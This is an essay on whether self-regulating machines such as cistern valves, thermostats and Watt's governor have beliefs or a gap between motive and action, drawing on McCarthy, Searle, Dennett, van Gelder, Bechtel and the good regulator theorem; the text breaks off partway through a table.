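# Whether self-regulating machines think, and whether anything separates their motives from their actions

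## The two claims and the terms they use

A self-regulating machine keeps some quantity close to a chosen value without anyone adjusting it from moment to moment. A room thermostat does this with temperature, and the governor of a steam engine does it with speed. Since the middle of the twentieth century, engineers and philosophers have disagreed about how far mental terms apply to such machines. They ask whether the machines have beliefs or purposes, and whether a machine that runs a program has reasons for what it does in anything like the way a person does.

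The first claim is that any machine that regulates itself must have at least a minimal kind of thought. The computer scientist John McCarthy came close to this in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), where he argued that it is sometimes correct to ascribe beliefs to a machine and used the thermostat as one example. The second claim is that a machine simply carries out the thought that somebody programmed into it, so nothing separates its motive from its action. This claim is related to the everyday remark that a computer only does what people tell it to do.

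Written out as arguments, the claims have premises that one can accept or reject separately. The argument for thought runs:

- T1. A self-regulating machine measures how far a variable stands from a reference value and acts to reduce the difference.
- T2. To do so it needs an internal state that represents the variable.
- T3. Whatever represents a variable and acts on the representation has at least a minimal kind of thought.
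- T4. Therefore every self-regulating machine must have at least a minimal kind of thought.

The argument against a gap runs:

- G1. A machine's program (or its construction, if it has no program) fixes what it does.
- G2. That program is the machine's motive.
- G3. The machine carries out the program directly, with nothing in between.
- G4. Therefore nothing separates the machine's motive from its action.

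The thermostat is a hard case for T3. The steam-engine governor is a hard case for T2, because it is debatable whether a governor represents speed at all. Homing torpedoes, self-stabilising devices and simple robots raise doubts about G2. Programs that compare options, and language models that state one judgement and act on another, are relevant to G3.

### Negative feedback in a toilet cistern

T1 describes negative feedback, a form of control in which a system measures how far it is from a reference value and acts to reduce the difference. The float valve in a toilet cistern is probably the simplest household example. A float on the water is attached to a hinged arm that opens and closes the inlet valve. The float is the sensor. The reference value, or set-point, is the water level at which the arm shuts the valve completely. The error is how far the water is below that level, and the correction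 is the water that the open valve lets in.

Flushing empties the tank, so the float drops and the valve opens wide. As the water rises the error shrinks and the valve closes by degrees. *Introduction to Feedback Control Systems*, a set of course notes, gives the relation as

u = l₁ / (l₁ + l₂) × e = K e

where e is the error and u the valve's opening. For an arm with its hinge at one end, l₁ is the distance from the hinge to the valve's attachment and l₂ the remaining distance to the float. Suppose the valve attaches a tenth of the way along, so that K is 0.1. A level 20 centimetres too low then opens the valve by 2 centimetres, a level 5 centimetres too low opens it by 5 millimetres, and at the set-point the opening is nil.

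The loop is designed to work without information about why water is missing. A flush, a leak and a person scooping out a jugful all lower the float, and the arm responds the same way to each. Teaching material from Brown University recommends negative feedback wherever an output should stay at a desired level despite changes in the load or the apparatus.

*The Things We Do* traces devices of this kind back to the water clock of the ancient Greek engineer Ktesibios, and presents the float valve as automation that spares people a tiresome job. IAPCT (2022), an association for the study of perceptual control theory (on which living things act to control what they perceive), compares an enslaved attendant who watches a tank and works its valve by hand with a device that does the same job. The same diagram fits both. Each has a target level, a comparison, and an action whose direction depends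 on whether there is too little water or too much and whose size depends on the error. The target may be a signal in the attendant's nervous system or, more simply, a mark on the wall of the tank.

The same loop describes the attendant and the float valve, but the diagram leaves out nearly everything else that goes on in the attendant's head. It also leaves open whether thinking belongs to the loop itself or is just how a human happens to close it. Much of the first claim's appeal comes from the likeness between the two, because the attendant plainly thinks while tending the tank, and this makes it tempting to credit the valve with a little thought too.

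### Self-regulation and self-control

In engineering and physiology, self-regulation is the keeping of a variable within limits by negative feedback, without outside help from moment to moment. Self-control is something people have or lack: holding to one's own judgement against a contrary impulse. The psychologists Baumeister, Vohs and Tice (2007), in *The Strength Model of Self-Control*, observe that many writers swap the two words freely, and that those who separate them keep "self-control" for the deliberate, conscious, effortful part of self-regulation. On that usage a body that holds its temperature steady regulates itself but exercises no self-control. (Their own theory, on which self-control draws on a limited store of energy, has since run into serious doubt, but the distinction does not depend on it.)

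Hofmann and Inzlicht (2026), in *Self-Regulation*, define self-control as resolving a conflict between two competing motives by advancing one over the other. A toilet cistern has no such conflict, because it fills to the mark and has no motive to stay empty.

The phrase "automated self-control" obscures these distinctions. An engineer can take "control" to mean regulation and "self" to mean "without an operator", in which case the phrase describes the cistern exactly. Most other readers will think of the human virtue, which involves a self, a judgement and an impulse that the judgement has to overcome. Anyone who accepts the phrase in the engineer's sense and then reasons from the human one is assuming, without argument, that the machine has a mind.

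Psychology's history makes the slide easier. Hofmann and Inzlicht recount that Charles Carver and Michael Scheier took the feedback loop from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, and used it to model how people pursue goals. "Self-regulation" now means more in psychology than in engineering. Hofmann and Inzlicht define it as guiding one's thoughts, feelings and actions in line with goals or standards. If T4 used the word in that sense, it would be close to a truism, since only something with thoughts can guide them. The claim is interesting only in the less demanding engineering sense used in T1, in which a cistern is self-regulating.

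### How little could count as thought

Whether T3 is plausible depends on which of four increasingly strict standards we use for "minimal thought".

The lowest standard requires a state that carries information. The height of the float in a cistern varies with the height of the water, so anyone who knows one can work out the other. The cistern meets this standard, but so does a puddle, which doesn't regulate anything but whose depth carries information about recent rain.

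A stricter standard requires a representation, meaning an internal state that stands for something, is used as standing for it, and can be wrong about it. The possibility of error is the hardest condition to establish. Suppose the float springs a leak and sits too low in a full tank. We can describe it as misrepresenting the water level, or as a broken float whose height now depends on both the water outside it and the water inside it. To prefer the first description, we need a reason to say that the float's height is supposed to indicate the level of the tank. The plumber's intentions provide one, but it is less clear that anything in the cistern does.

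On the third standard, minimal thought is a belief and a goal that together explain an action, where either could have been paired with a different belief or goal. For example, someone who believes the tank is low will open the tap if they want it full, but leave it shut if they want it drained. The cistern resembles this slightly. If its set-point is lowered, a float height that used to hold the valve open now leaves it closed. The dispute over the thermostat is largely about whether this is enough to call the float height a belief and the set-point a goal.

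The most demanding standard is inference among beliefs. A householder who notices that the cistern keeps refilling, and knows that nobody has flushed it, concludes that the outlet leaks. This requires several beliefs and a way to combine their contents. The cistern has only one relevant state and nothing to combine it with.

The argument for thought works only if a single standard makes both T2 and T3 true, and it is hard to find one that does. T2 is easy to defend under the lowest of these standards, since regulating by feedback does seem to need some state that varies with the regulated variable. But T3 looks weak under that standard, because few people would call a float's height a thought. Higher standards make T3 more plausible but T2 harder to defend, since it is not obvious that every regulator contains a representation that can be wrong, let alone beliefs.

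Whether a system is conscious is a separate question from whether it thinks. T1 to T4 do not mention feeling, and a system might draw inferences without there being anything it feels like to be that system.

### What "must" could mean

The evidence needed to support T4 depends on the sense of "must" in it. In the first sense, the claim is true by definition. If "minimal thought" just means an information-carrying state that guides a correction, then self-regulating machines think, and nobody needs to inspect one to find out. But the claim then adds nothing to what we already know about cisterns from their plumbing. A critic who defines thought by inference can also conclude, by definition, that these machines don't think.

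In a second sense, we must ascribe thought to the machine because no other account explains its behaviour as well. McCarthy has this sense in mind when he holds that ascribing beliefs, intentions and wants to a machine is sometimes necessary to express what is known about its state. Someone may know what a complicated program is trying to do and what information it has, but very little about its circuits, and mental vocabulary is useful to that person. It adds hardly anything to an account of the cistern, whose behaviour follows from the lever equation and the rate of flow. McCarthy writes "sometimes", and adds that one should ascribe such qualities conservatively, so his thesis is much weaker than T4, which covers every self-regulating machine.

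Third, a theorem could show that any regulator that meets certain conditions must contain a certain kind of structure, such as a model of what it regulates. That would be the strongest support available for T2. How far it supports T2 would still depend on whether real machines meet the conditions, and on whether "model" in the theorem means the same as "representation" in T2. Even a proof of T2 would not settle T3, which is a philosophical question.

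### What the gap could be

The second claim is that there is no gap between motive and action, but "gap" has three meanings that are easy to confuse. For example, a woman decides at night to get up at six and go running. When the alarm rings, she wakes up and thinks it would be better to get up, but she stays in bed.

One gap in her case is an intermediate step between wanting to run and acting on that desire, in which she compares the run with the warm bed. This step would still have occurred if she had jumped up immediately afterwards, so this kind of gap doesn't require any failure.

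Another is mismatch, where she acts against what she judges best. Philosophers call this weakness of will, or akrasia. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) reports Donald Davidson's definition, which has three conditions. The agent does one thing intentionally, believes that an alternative is open to her, and judges that, all things considered, the alternative would be better. Sleeping through the alarm would fail the first condition, and waking up paralysed would normally fail the second. The definition also excludes breakdowns. When grit holds a cistern's valve open and the tank overflows, the water rises above the set-point, but the cistern has not acted against a judgement.

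Some philosophers doubt that this mismatch happens even in people. R. M. Hare held that sincerely judging that one ought to do something involves doing it, if one can. On his view, the woman either could not get up or did not really think she ought to; perhaps she only meant that other people would say so. Davidson thought people certainly do act against their judgement, but he saw why one might deny it. It seems to conflict with two attractive principles: that people who judge one option better want it more, and that people who want one option more will choose it if they intentionally do either. He made room for weakness of will by distinguishing the judgement that the reasons on balance favour getting up from the outright conclusion that getting up is better. The woman reaches the first but not the second. Michael Bratman objected that people seem able to reach the outright conclusion and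 still act against it, and his objection fits the ordinary experience of lying in bed rather well.

If Hare is right, the absence of mismatch would not distinguish a machine from a human being, and on this reading the second claim would be much less interesting.

Richard Holton defines weakness of will differently, as giving up a resolution when faced with the temptation it was meant to defeat. The woman might persuade herself at one minute past six that sleep is better for her after all. She then acts in line with her present judgement but against last night's resolution. We can also ask whether a machine's action departs from a judgement it has now or from a plan it adopted earlier.

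The last meaning is open choice, which comes from the philosopher John Searle's *Rationality in Action*. By his definition, quoted in a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, we do not normally experience one stage of deliberation or voluntary action as causally sufficient for the next. The woman has reasons for getting up and reasons for staying put, and it still seems to her that she has to decide. The argument for thought could leave conscious experience aside, but this definition depends on it. A machine that experiences nothing cannot have a gap in this sense, however elaborate its deliberations.

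G3 therefore combines three premises. A machine might compare options, and so have an intermediate step, without ever acting against the result of the comparison. It might also compare options and act against the result, but still have no experience of open choice.

### Whose motive it is

A motive is a state of the agent that favours an outcome and helps explain why the agent acts. The woman's wish to run is plainly her own. The set-point of a cistern is a harder case, because it depends on the wishes of whoever wants a full tank. IAPCT's example of an attendant shows that a target can explain what an agent does without being what the agent cares about. The attendant keeps the water at a mark that somebody else wants, and has other motives, such as avoiding punishment.

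G2 does not account for the difference between the designer's motive and the machine's own. If "the machine's motive" means the designer's, many things can separate it from the machine's action, including a badly written program, a worn part or a situation the designer never thought of. If it means a goal that belongs to the machine itself, somebody has to show that the machine has one, and the existence of a program is not enough to show that.

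The claim that self-regulating machines think is also in tension with the claim that nothing separates their motives from their actions. The two are consistent if the standard for thought is low, since a float's height can carry information and move the valve directly. But if thinking requires beliefs and goals, something has to combine them before the machine acts, and if it requires inference, there are intermediate steps by definition. So the more thought the first claim attributes to a machine, the harder the second is to maintain, at least if a gap between motive and action means an intermediate step. A defender of the second claim could reply that the only thought involved is the programmer's, but that would give up the first claim.

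## The room thermostat: does it have beliefs?

A simple room thermostat can only switch the heat on or off, while a cistern's float opens its valve by degrees. Philosophers have given the thermostat far more attention than the cistern, largely because McCarthy ascribed three beliefs and a goal to it in 1979. His reasons rest on a test of when it is worth calling a state a belief. They are more cautious than the claim that self-regulating machines must think, which the ascription seems to support directly.

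### Three beliefs and one goal

McCarthy's thermostat turns the heat on when the room is one degree below the chosen temperature, and off when the room is one degree above. In the two-degree band between those points it leaves the heat as it is. (Without such a band, a furnace would keep switching on and off around the set-point.)

McCarthy ascribes to the thermostat three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room be OK. When it believes the room is too cold or too hot, it sends a message to the furnace. He ascribes nothing else to it, so it has no opinion about the weather, who won the battle of Waterloo, or even whether the heat is on, and it has no beliefs about its own beliefs.

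McCarthy writes the ascription of belief as a predicate B(s, p), which is true when a machine in state s counts as believing the sentence p. If the dial is at 20 degrees and the room is at 18, the predicate is true for "The room is too cold" and false for "The room is too hot" and "The room is OK". McCarthy uses sentences in our language for convenience and does not suppose that the machine contains anything like them. He therefore sees no need to say that a thermostat understands the concept "too cold".

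Anyone can write down such a predicate for any object, so we need a way to tell good ones from bad. McCarthy thinks no single formula can pick out the beliefs of every machine. He proposes a second-order definition, which applies to whole predicates, in which β(W, M, B) holds when B is a good notion of belief for machine M in world W. B is good if it ascribes the beliefs we would expect M to have, whether or not they are true.

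He admits that the criteria are loose. A set of beliefs should contain the obvious consequences of its members and be as consistent as possible. It should change for sensible reasons, such as a new observation. The machine should mostly do what it believes will achieve its goals. If it makes assertions, they should match its beliefs unless we have reason to ascribe a goal that involves lying.

The last criterion is economy. Suppose the predicate B₂ ascribes every belief that B₁ does in every state, and at least one more in some state. If B₁ accounts for all the same outputs and changes of state, McCarthy prefers B₁. Saying that a stone believes it is in the right place and wants to stay there would not help explain anything the stone does, so the best predicate for it ascribes no beliefs. Complexity does not settle whether a machine has beliefs. McCarthy remarks that cars are more complex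 than thermostats, yet it is hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to them.

The thermostat does fairly well by these criteria. Its beliefs come from observation and lead to action that suits the goal. They are also consistent, if only because the predicate never assigns more than one belief to a state. But the thermostat does no reasoning, and McCarthy says ascribing beliefs to it is of "modest intellectual benefit".

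### What happens at 20 degrees

With the dial at 20, the heat comes on at 19 and goes off at 21. Suppose the room starts at 17 on a winter morning. The heat stays on until the room reaches 21, then stays off until the room cools to 19.

| Room temperature | Ascribed belief | Heat while the room warms up | Heat while the room cools down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | too cold | on | comes on |
| 20 | OK | on | off |
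| 21 | too hot | goes off | off |

The room passes through 20 degrees twice, once while warming with the heat on and once while cooling with the heat off. The thermostat's belief ("OK") and its goal are the same both times. Whether the heat is on depends on whether the room was last at 19 or 21 degrees. The position of some switch in the system records this, but McCarthy's predicate leaves it out.

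One way to solve this problem is to count only the thermostat's messages to the furnace as outputs. "OK" then always goes with sending no message, and the furnace stays on or off until the next message. That works if the furnace has a switch that holds its position, but in some thermostats the switch is part of the thermostat. Another solution is to add a fourth belief, "The heat is on". This would be consistent with economy, because the belief would account for something that the other three do not, but it seems to add little beyond a new name for the position of a switch.

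The three beliefs explain why the thermostat changes the heat when it does, but we cannot tell from them whether the heat is on. McCarthy expects this kind of incompleteness. He says we can never fully predict what people do from mental structure alone, even if the underlying physical process is determinate. We have no complete physical account of people to use instead, whereas we can give one for the thermostat in a sentence or two.

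The switch settings determine the contents of the beliefs attributed to the thermostat. "Too cold" applies at 19 degrees because the switch closes at that temperature, whether or not anyone in the room feels cold. So saying that the thermostat turned on the heat because it believed the room was too cold is close to saying that it turned on the heat because the room had reached the temperature at which it does so.

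### Legitimate but unnecessary

McCarthy says that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to thermostats to study them. He calls the ascription legitimate, and admits that he insists on this partly to provoke people who think all such talk is sloppy. In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, an article for general readers, McCarthy (1983) compares the thermostat to a small number and says that if we only ever wanted to think about zero and one, we would not bother with the concept of number. In an earlier draft of the article, he explains that he picked the thermostat because one can understand it without the concept of belief. A simple case that we understand both ways shows how the two descriptions are related.

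McCarthy argues that mental terms are useful when people cannot find out enough about a machine in other ways. Even someone who has a program's full listing usually cannot observe its state at a given moment, and a simulation might run a billion times too slowly to be useful. These difficulties hardly apply to a thermostat, since anyone can read the room temperature and listen for the furnace. The one benefit McCarthy mentions is that the same three beliefs fit thermostats that measure temperature in quite different ways, but a description in terms of a set-point and an error fits them equally well.

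He therefore gives no support to the "must" in T4. He even suggests that ascribing mental qualities is "perhaps never logically required even for humans". He also does not appeal to any general result, such as the good regulator theorem, to show that regulation needs an internal model.

### A candle, a stuck valve and cut wires

Mental terms are most useful for describing thermostats when something goes wrong. McCarthy's house had thermostats upstairs and downstairs that controlled the flow of hot water to each floor, and a furnace thermostat that controlled the water's temperature. When it was too hot upstairs, he considered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. Neither was mistaken. A controller had "tried" to turn off the flow, but a valve had stuck. The household had to shut down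 the whole system until the house cooled, and then let both floors warm up together. The system could physically have done the same, but nothing in it registered the stuck valve, so McCarthy does not ascribe to it the knowledge that its action had failed.

McCarthy next imagines a thermostat with its wires to the furnace cut. He would still like to say that it knows whether the room is too cold, because this might help someone repair it. The thermostat no longer affects the room, so ascribing knowledge to it cannot just be shorthand for what it does. McCarthy justifies the ascription by saying that we are entitled to distinguish a broken temperature control system from a mere collection of parts. That seems right, but "broken" makes sense only relative to what somebody wants the thing to do. Someone who found the same parts in a scrapyard and had no idea what they were for would have no reason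 to say that the parts knew anything.

*Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (McCarthy, 1980) gives a third case, in which one can tell a child that a candle held under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so that it turns off the furnace. The candle produces a false belief, whereas with the stuck valve the belief was true and the action failed. This distinction helps a householder decide what to check first. A heating engineer would describe the same two faults as a misleading sensor reading and a faulty valve.

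The stuck valve was a breakdown, like the grit in the cistern's valve. It came between what the controller was set to do and what happened upstairs, but it is not a counterexample to G3, because a breakdown is not a gap in any of the three senses that matter for the second claim.

### Searle's objection and McCarthy's reply

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) attacks what he calls strong AI, the view that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. The paper is best known for the Chinese room, in which a man follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols without understanding Chinese. That argument is about programs, so Searle deals separately with McCarthy's thermostat, which has no program.

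Searle asks what it would take for "that hunk of metal on the wall" to have real beliefs. They would need propositional content (something that is believed) and conditions of satisfaction (how the world must be for the belief to be true). They could also be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious. Searle thinks the thermostat is not a candidate. If it had beliefs, he says, then so would the telephone, the adding machine and the light switch, and "the mind is everywhere". He argues that a science of the mind should tell us what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers, and that a theory on which they all have beliefs cannot do this.

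Searle also says that we naturally describe a door as "knowing" when to open, or a thermostat as "perceiving" a change in temperature, because our tools are extensions of our purposes. He regards such remarks as metaphors that prove nothing. He returned to the thermostat in *Beer Cans & Meat Machines* (Searle, 1984), one of his BBC Reith Lectures, where he recalls asking McCarthy what his thermostat believed. McCarthy told him that it believed it was too hot, too cold or just right in here.

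The objection is least persuasive at its starting point. Searle says he is not arguing against McCarthy here. He takes it as fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, and concludes that any theory that implies otherwise is false. But theories sometimes correct the classifications people start with, as when biologists stopped counting whales as fish. The worry about "everywhere" is more serious, because if the word "belief" applied to every machine in the house, we would learn very little about any of them by using it.

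McCarthy replied that Searle had misunderstood him. He does not ascribe beliefs to all machinery, and excludes telephones, light switches and calculators. He says we should ascribe beliefs only where that is the best way to express what somebody knows about a system, and where the beliefs satisfy criteria like those of 1979. He says thermostats are "sometimes" such systems, and compares including them to including 0 and 1 among the numbers. In the 1983 draft he adds that a stone would be 0 if the thermostat is 1.

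*Themes from John Searle* (McCarthy, 1987), a set of notes, is McCarthy's fullest defence of the comparison. He argues that a rule excluding simple cases would be as arbitrary and ugly as one that excluded 0 and 1 from the numbers. To avoid a quarrel over words, he refers to "weak" mental qualities, which are internal states related to behaviour in some of the ways a person's mental qualities are. A machine could have a few weak beliefs and goals without much else. But he admits that the distinction between weak and genuine mental qualities "isn't clear to me".

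This is probably the best reply open to McCarthy, and it does answer the charge that the mind is everywhere, but it makes whether a thermostat has beliefs depend on who is describing it. Talk of beliefs may be the best way for a child to express what it knows about the thermostat, but not for an engineer. Searle had already ruled this out by insisting that the difference between mental and non-mental things must lie in the things themselves and not in the eye of the beholder. In *Notes for 1984 Sept 4 discussion with John Searle*, McCarthy (1984) traces the disagreement to where each of them starts. Searle asks "How do I know?", while McCarthy asks how some other person or thing knows. Someone who starts from their own beliefs will find the thermostat's three states a very poor match, while someone who starts from the outside will see both people and thermostats as systems whose behaviour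 needs explaining.

McCarthy answers the charge that belief depends on the observer by comparing the search for a good belief predicate to solving a cryptogram. We can rarely prove that a solution is the only one, but we almost never find two for a reasonably long message. His later paper *Philosophical and Scientific Presuppositions of Logical AI* puts the threshold for a simple substitution cipher in English at about 21 letters. Shorter ciphers usually have several solutions, and longer ones have only one. By analogy, there may be only one good way to ascribe beliefs to something whose behavior is rich and varied.

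A thermostat's behavior, like a very short cryptogram, can be read in more than one way. McCarthy offers a second set of beliefs for it, with one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be, and says it is not clear which set is better. So his argument that beliefs are not just the observer's interpretation works for people, and perhaps for complicated programs, but fails for the thermostat.

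### Dennett's intentional stance

McCarthy acknowledges that his view is close to that of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do, and McCarthy applies them to the thermostat. In the physical stance, we study its parts, such as the strip of two metals that bends as it warms. In the design stance, we consider what it is for, which is enough to work out how to set it. In the intentional stance, we ascribe beliefs and goals to it and expect it to do what it believes will achieve those goals. According to *Dennett's Ark*, in the London Review of Books, Dennett justifies the intentional stance on the grounds that it works, and he sometimes extends it even to a thermostat.

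Ascribing beliefs to an ordinary thermostat works no better than the design stance. Someone who knows only that the device keeps the room near the number on the dial can predict everything that the three beliefs predict. McCarthy imagines a climate controller for which this would no longer be true. It knows what temperature each family member likes and can detect who is in the room. If the room is uncomfortable, the controller may have confused you with Grandpa, or it may give his comfort more weight than yours and be keeping the room hot in case he comes in. A child could understand these explanations without being able to read the manual.

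In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett describes two opposing views of belief. On the first, having a belief is like having a virus, an objective matter of what is inside the person. On the second, it is more like having style or talent, which depends partly on interpretation. Dennett accepts part of each view. He thinks the patterns in behaviour are real, but that we can see them only by taking the intentional stance.

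On Dennett's view, a thermostat's states barely count as beliefs, because they could be about almost anything. The same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank if it were connected to a float and a valve, with no change inside it. If the thermostat had more ways to detect conditions in the room and respond to them, it could do fewer other jobs unaltered, and we would have better reason to say that its states are about this room. Dennett thinks the device would not start to have real representations at any particular moment as these connections were added, so he sees no sharp line between thermostats and richer believers such as ourselves.

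He may well be right about that, but it doesn't follow that the thermostat has beliefs. A room at 5 degrees is not warm, even though there is no exact temperature at which a room becomes warm. Similarly, the thermostat may not be far enough along a continuum with people at one end for the word "belief" to be worth using. The continuum gives even less support to the "must" in T4, which needs a minimum that every self-regulating machine reaches.

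### What it is like to be a thermostat

In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), the philosopher David Chalmers asks what it might be like to be a thermostat. He takes this question about experience seriously because of a hypothesis, quoted in Logos con carne's *Chalmers Again* (2019), that information, or at least some of it, has a phenomenal aspect (how things feel) as well as a physical one. His *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"* gives a reason to look for very simple cases. If some systems have rich experience and others have none, there should be systems in between with simple experience. He imagines a traumatised creature that has lost every sensory distinction except hot and cold, and suggests that the thermostat could serve as a model of experience that basic. The suggestion is very speculative, and even if true, it would not support T4, because a bare experience of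 heat is not a belief that the room is too hot.

### Which standards the thermostat meets

The lowest standard for minimal thought is having a state that carries information. The thermostat easily meets it because the bend of its metal strip varies with the temperature.

It is less clear whether the thermostat represents anything, because a representation must be capable of being wrong. When a candle heats the air around the strip, the strip's bend is correct if it stands for the temperature of that air and wrong if it stands for the temperature of the room. We take it to stand for the room's temperature because people who make and buy thermostats want to keep rooms at a steady temperature. The thermostat therefore represents the room if its makers' and users' purposes can settle what its states stand for, and probably not otherwise. Fred Dretske's distinction between designed and learned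 causes of behaviour bears on whether those purposes are enough.

Under the standard of a belief joined to a goal, one belief should lead to different actions when it is paired with different goals. McCarthy's alternative set of beliefs meets this standard better than his three-belief version. Suppose the room is at 18 degrees and somebody turns the dial from 20 down to 16. In the three-belief version, the belief changes from "too cold" to "too hot" although the room has not changed, and the goal, "The room should be OK", stays the same. The dial setting, the nearest thing the thermostat has to a goal, has therefore become part of the belief. In the alternative version, the belief that the room is at 18 stays the same, the target temperature changes from 20 to 16, and the heat goes off.

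However, a person who is cold and wants to be warm lights the stove because they also believe that stoves give heat. McCarthy ascribes no such belief to the thermostat, and its wiring takes the place of one. If an electrician mistakenly connected it to an air conditioner instead of the furnace, it would switch on the cooling in a cold room and leave it on as the room got colder. The thermostat thus meets this standard only in a reduced form, because somebody else supplied the connection between the goal and the means. Anyone who calls that thought can count the thermostat as an example for T3, which McCarthy's argument permits but does not require.

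The thermostat does not meet the standard of inference. On the three-belief version, it never has two beliefs at once, so it has nothing to combine. On the other version, it compares two numbers but draws no further conclusion from the result. In a house like McCarthy's, a controller could make an inference if it registered both that it had signalled the valve to close and that hot water was still flowing. It could then conclude that the valve had stuck.

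## Watt's steam-engine governor: does regulation require an internal model?

The second premise of the argument for thought (T2) is that a self-regulating machine needs an internal state that represents what it regulates. Philosophers who reject T2 often cite the centrifugal governor, which uses two swinging balls and a valve to keep a steam engine at a fairly steady speed. But *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, by the cyberneticians Conant and Ashby (1970), offers a proof that seems to show that a regulator must have an internal model. What the example and the proof show about T2 depends heavily on what "represents" and "model" mean.

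### From engine speed to throttle

A steam engine speeds up when its steam pressure rises or when the machinery it drives has less work to do. The governor counteracts this as follows:

1. The flywheel turns a vertical spindle at a speed proportional to its own.
2. Two hinged arms hang from the spindle, each with a metal ball at its end. As the spindle turns faster, the balls swing outwards and upwards.
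3. The rising arms pull on a linkage that partly closes the throttle valve.
4. Less steam reaches the engine, so it slows down and the arms sink.

If the engine runs too slowly, the arms drop, the valve opens wider and the engine picks up speed. A standard equation for the arms is

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

where θ is the arms' angle from the vertical, ω the engine's speed, n the gearing between engine and spindle, l the length of the arms, g the acceleration due to gravity and r the friction at the hinges. Once the arms hold still, everything involving a change in θ is zero, which leaves cos θ = g / (l(nω)²). Arms 30 centimetres long then settle at about 34 degrees when the spindle turns 60 times a minute, and at about 45 degrees when it turns 65 times a minute. They take time to get there, because the speed determines how the arms accelerate and not where they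 are.

No separate part of the governor stores a target speed. The linkage determines the valve opening for each arm angle, and so the speed at which the engine settles under a given load. A heavier load needs more steam, and the arms let in more steam only when they hang lower, so the engine settles at a slightly lower speed.

Histories of control usually give 1788 as the year James Watt adapted the centrifugal governor to the steam engine. The philosopher Hans Jonas dates Watt's patent to 1782, but the later date is safer. Millers had used centrifugal governors in windmills since the seventeenth century, so Watt did not invent the device.

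### Van Gelder's computational governor

In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), the philosopher Timothy van Gelder used the governor to show how a system could behave intelligently without representations, though he did not claim that the governor itself was intelligent. He wanted cognitive scientists to describe minds as they would describe the governor, with equations for quantities that continuously change one another.

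Tim van Gelder compared Watt's device with an imaginary computational governor that does the same job. The computational governor measures the flywheel's speed and compares it with the desired speed. If the two differ, it measures the steam pressure, calculates the pressure change needed and the valve adjustment that would produce it, makes the adjustment and starts again. This machine needs internal symbols for speeds and pressures. Watt's governor doesn't work through a sequence of steps, because its arms and valve move while the speed is still changing.

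The comparison also matters for G3, the premise that a machine carries out its program with nothing in between. The computational governor has intermediate steps and Watt's has none that we can easily separate, yet both regulate the same engine. Whether anything comes in between therefore depends on how the regulator was built, and we can't infer it from the fact that the machine regulates itself.

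### Does the arm angle stand for the speed?

Van Gelder gave four reasons for denying that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed. The philosopher William Bechtel answered each of them in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998). On his account, a representation involves something represented, a state that carries information about it, and a user that relies on the state because it carries that information. In the governor, the flywheel's speed is the thing represented, the angle of the arms is the state, and the valve is the user.

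Van Gelder begins by observing that ordinary explanations of the governor never mention representations, which suggests that the notion isn't needed to explain it. Bechtel replies that these explanations include the idea, even if they may not use the word. Because a flywheel's speed cannot open a valve directly, Watt added the spindle and arms to convert the speed into a form the valve mechanism could use, and anyone explaining the device to a beginner would point this out first.

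Van Gelder also argued that a correlation between arm angle and engine speed would not be enough for representation. Bechtel agrees, and therefore requires that a representation also have a user. A puddle's depth carries information about recent rain but has no user in this sense, whereas the angle of the governor's arms does.

Van Gelder then denied that the arms' angle even properly correlates with the engine's speed, because the arms lag behind the speed except at equilibrium. When a load comes off and the spindle jumps from 60 to 65 turns a minute, the arms briefly stay near 34 degrees. Bechtel answered that representations can be late and partly wrong. He borrowed the philosopher Ruth Millikan's example of a radiation-leak detector whose alarms still represent leaks, even though every alarm so far has been false.

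This reply preserves the correlation and also allows for error, which a representation has to be capable of. A slipping drive between the flywheel and the spindle would cause a worse error than the lag. The arms would drop as though the engine had stopped, the valve would open wide and the engine would race. Bechtel could call this misrepresentation, which is a fairly natural description of the fault.

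Van Gelder thought his last reason was the deepest. The arms' angle and the engine's speed are always changing each other, and he considered "standing for" too simple a notion to describe that relationship. But a speedometer needle still represents a car's speed when the driver responds to it by easing off the accelerator, which changes the speed it shows. Bechtel seems right that a state can stand for something to which it is dynamically coupled.

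The psychologist François Tonneau traces the disagreement to different conceptions of representation, which helps explain why the exchange did not end it. Bechtel's reply partly persuaded one psychology blogger who was sympathetic to van Gelder. The blogger's post *What else could it be?* (2010) presents van Gelder's argument as an alternative to mental representation. In *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015), the blogger largely accepts Bechtel's view of the governor but still denies that cognition needs internal representations.

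Bechtel's case for T2 is the better one here, but it implies that the governor depends on human purposes, just as the thermostat does. He holds that a state represents something only if its function is to carry information about that thing, and that functions come from biological or social selection. The arms get their function from Watt and the people who bought his engines. Bechtel also calls the arm angle a "very low-level" representation, and suggests that van Gelder's real target may have been concepts and symbols used in reasoning.

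### The good regulator theorem of 1970

Even if the arms represent the engine's present speed, nothing in them corresponds to how the engine would respond to more steam. Conant and Ashby appear to require something of that sort when they claim that a good regulator must be a model of the whole system. Their setting has these parts:

- S is the set of events that can occur in the system, with fixed probabilities.
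- R is the set of responses open to the regulator.
- Z is the set of outcomes, and a function ψ assigns one outcome to each combination of a response and an event.

A regulator is a rule giving the probability of each response to each event, p(R|S). Conant and Ashby measure its success by the entropy of the outcomes,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

which is zero if the same outcome always occurs and grows as the outcomes become more varied. A regulator is optimal if no other has a lower H(Z). They prove that the simplest optimal regulator's responses are a function of the system's events. In other words, there is a mapping h from S to R such that the regulator always answers event s with response h(s).

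Suppose an engine faces three equally likely loads and its valve has three settings. The engine is "steady" when its speed is within a few per cent of the target.

| Load | Valve a quarter open | Valve half open | Valve fully open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | steady | fast | fast |
| Medium | slow | steady | fast |
| Heavy | slow | steady | steady |

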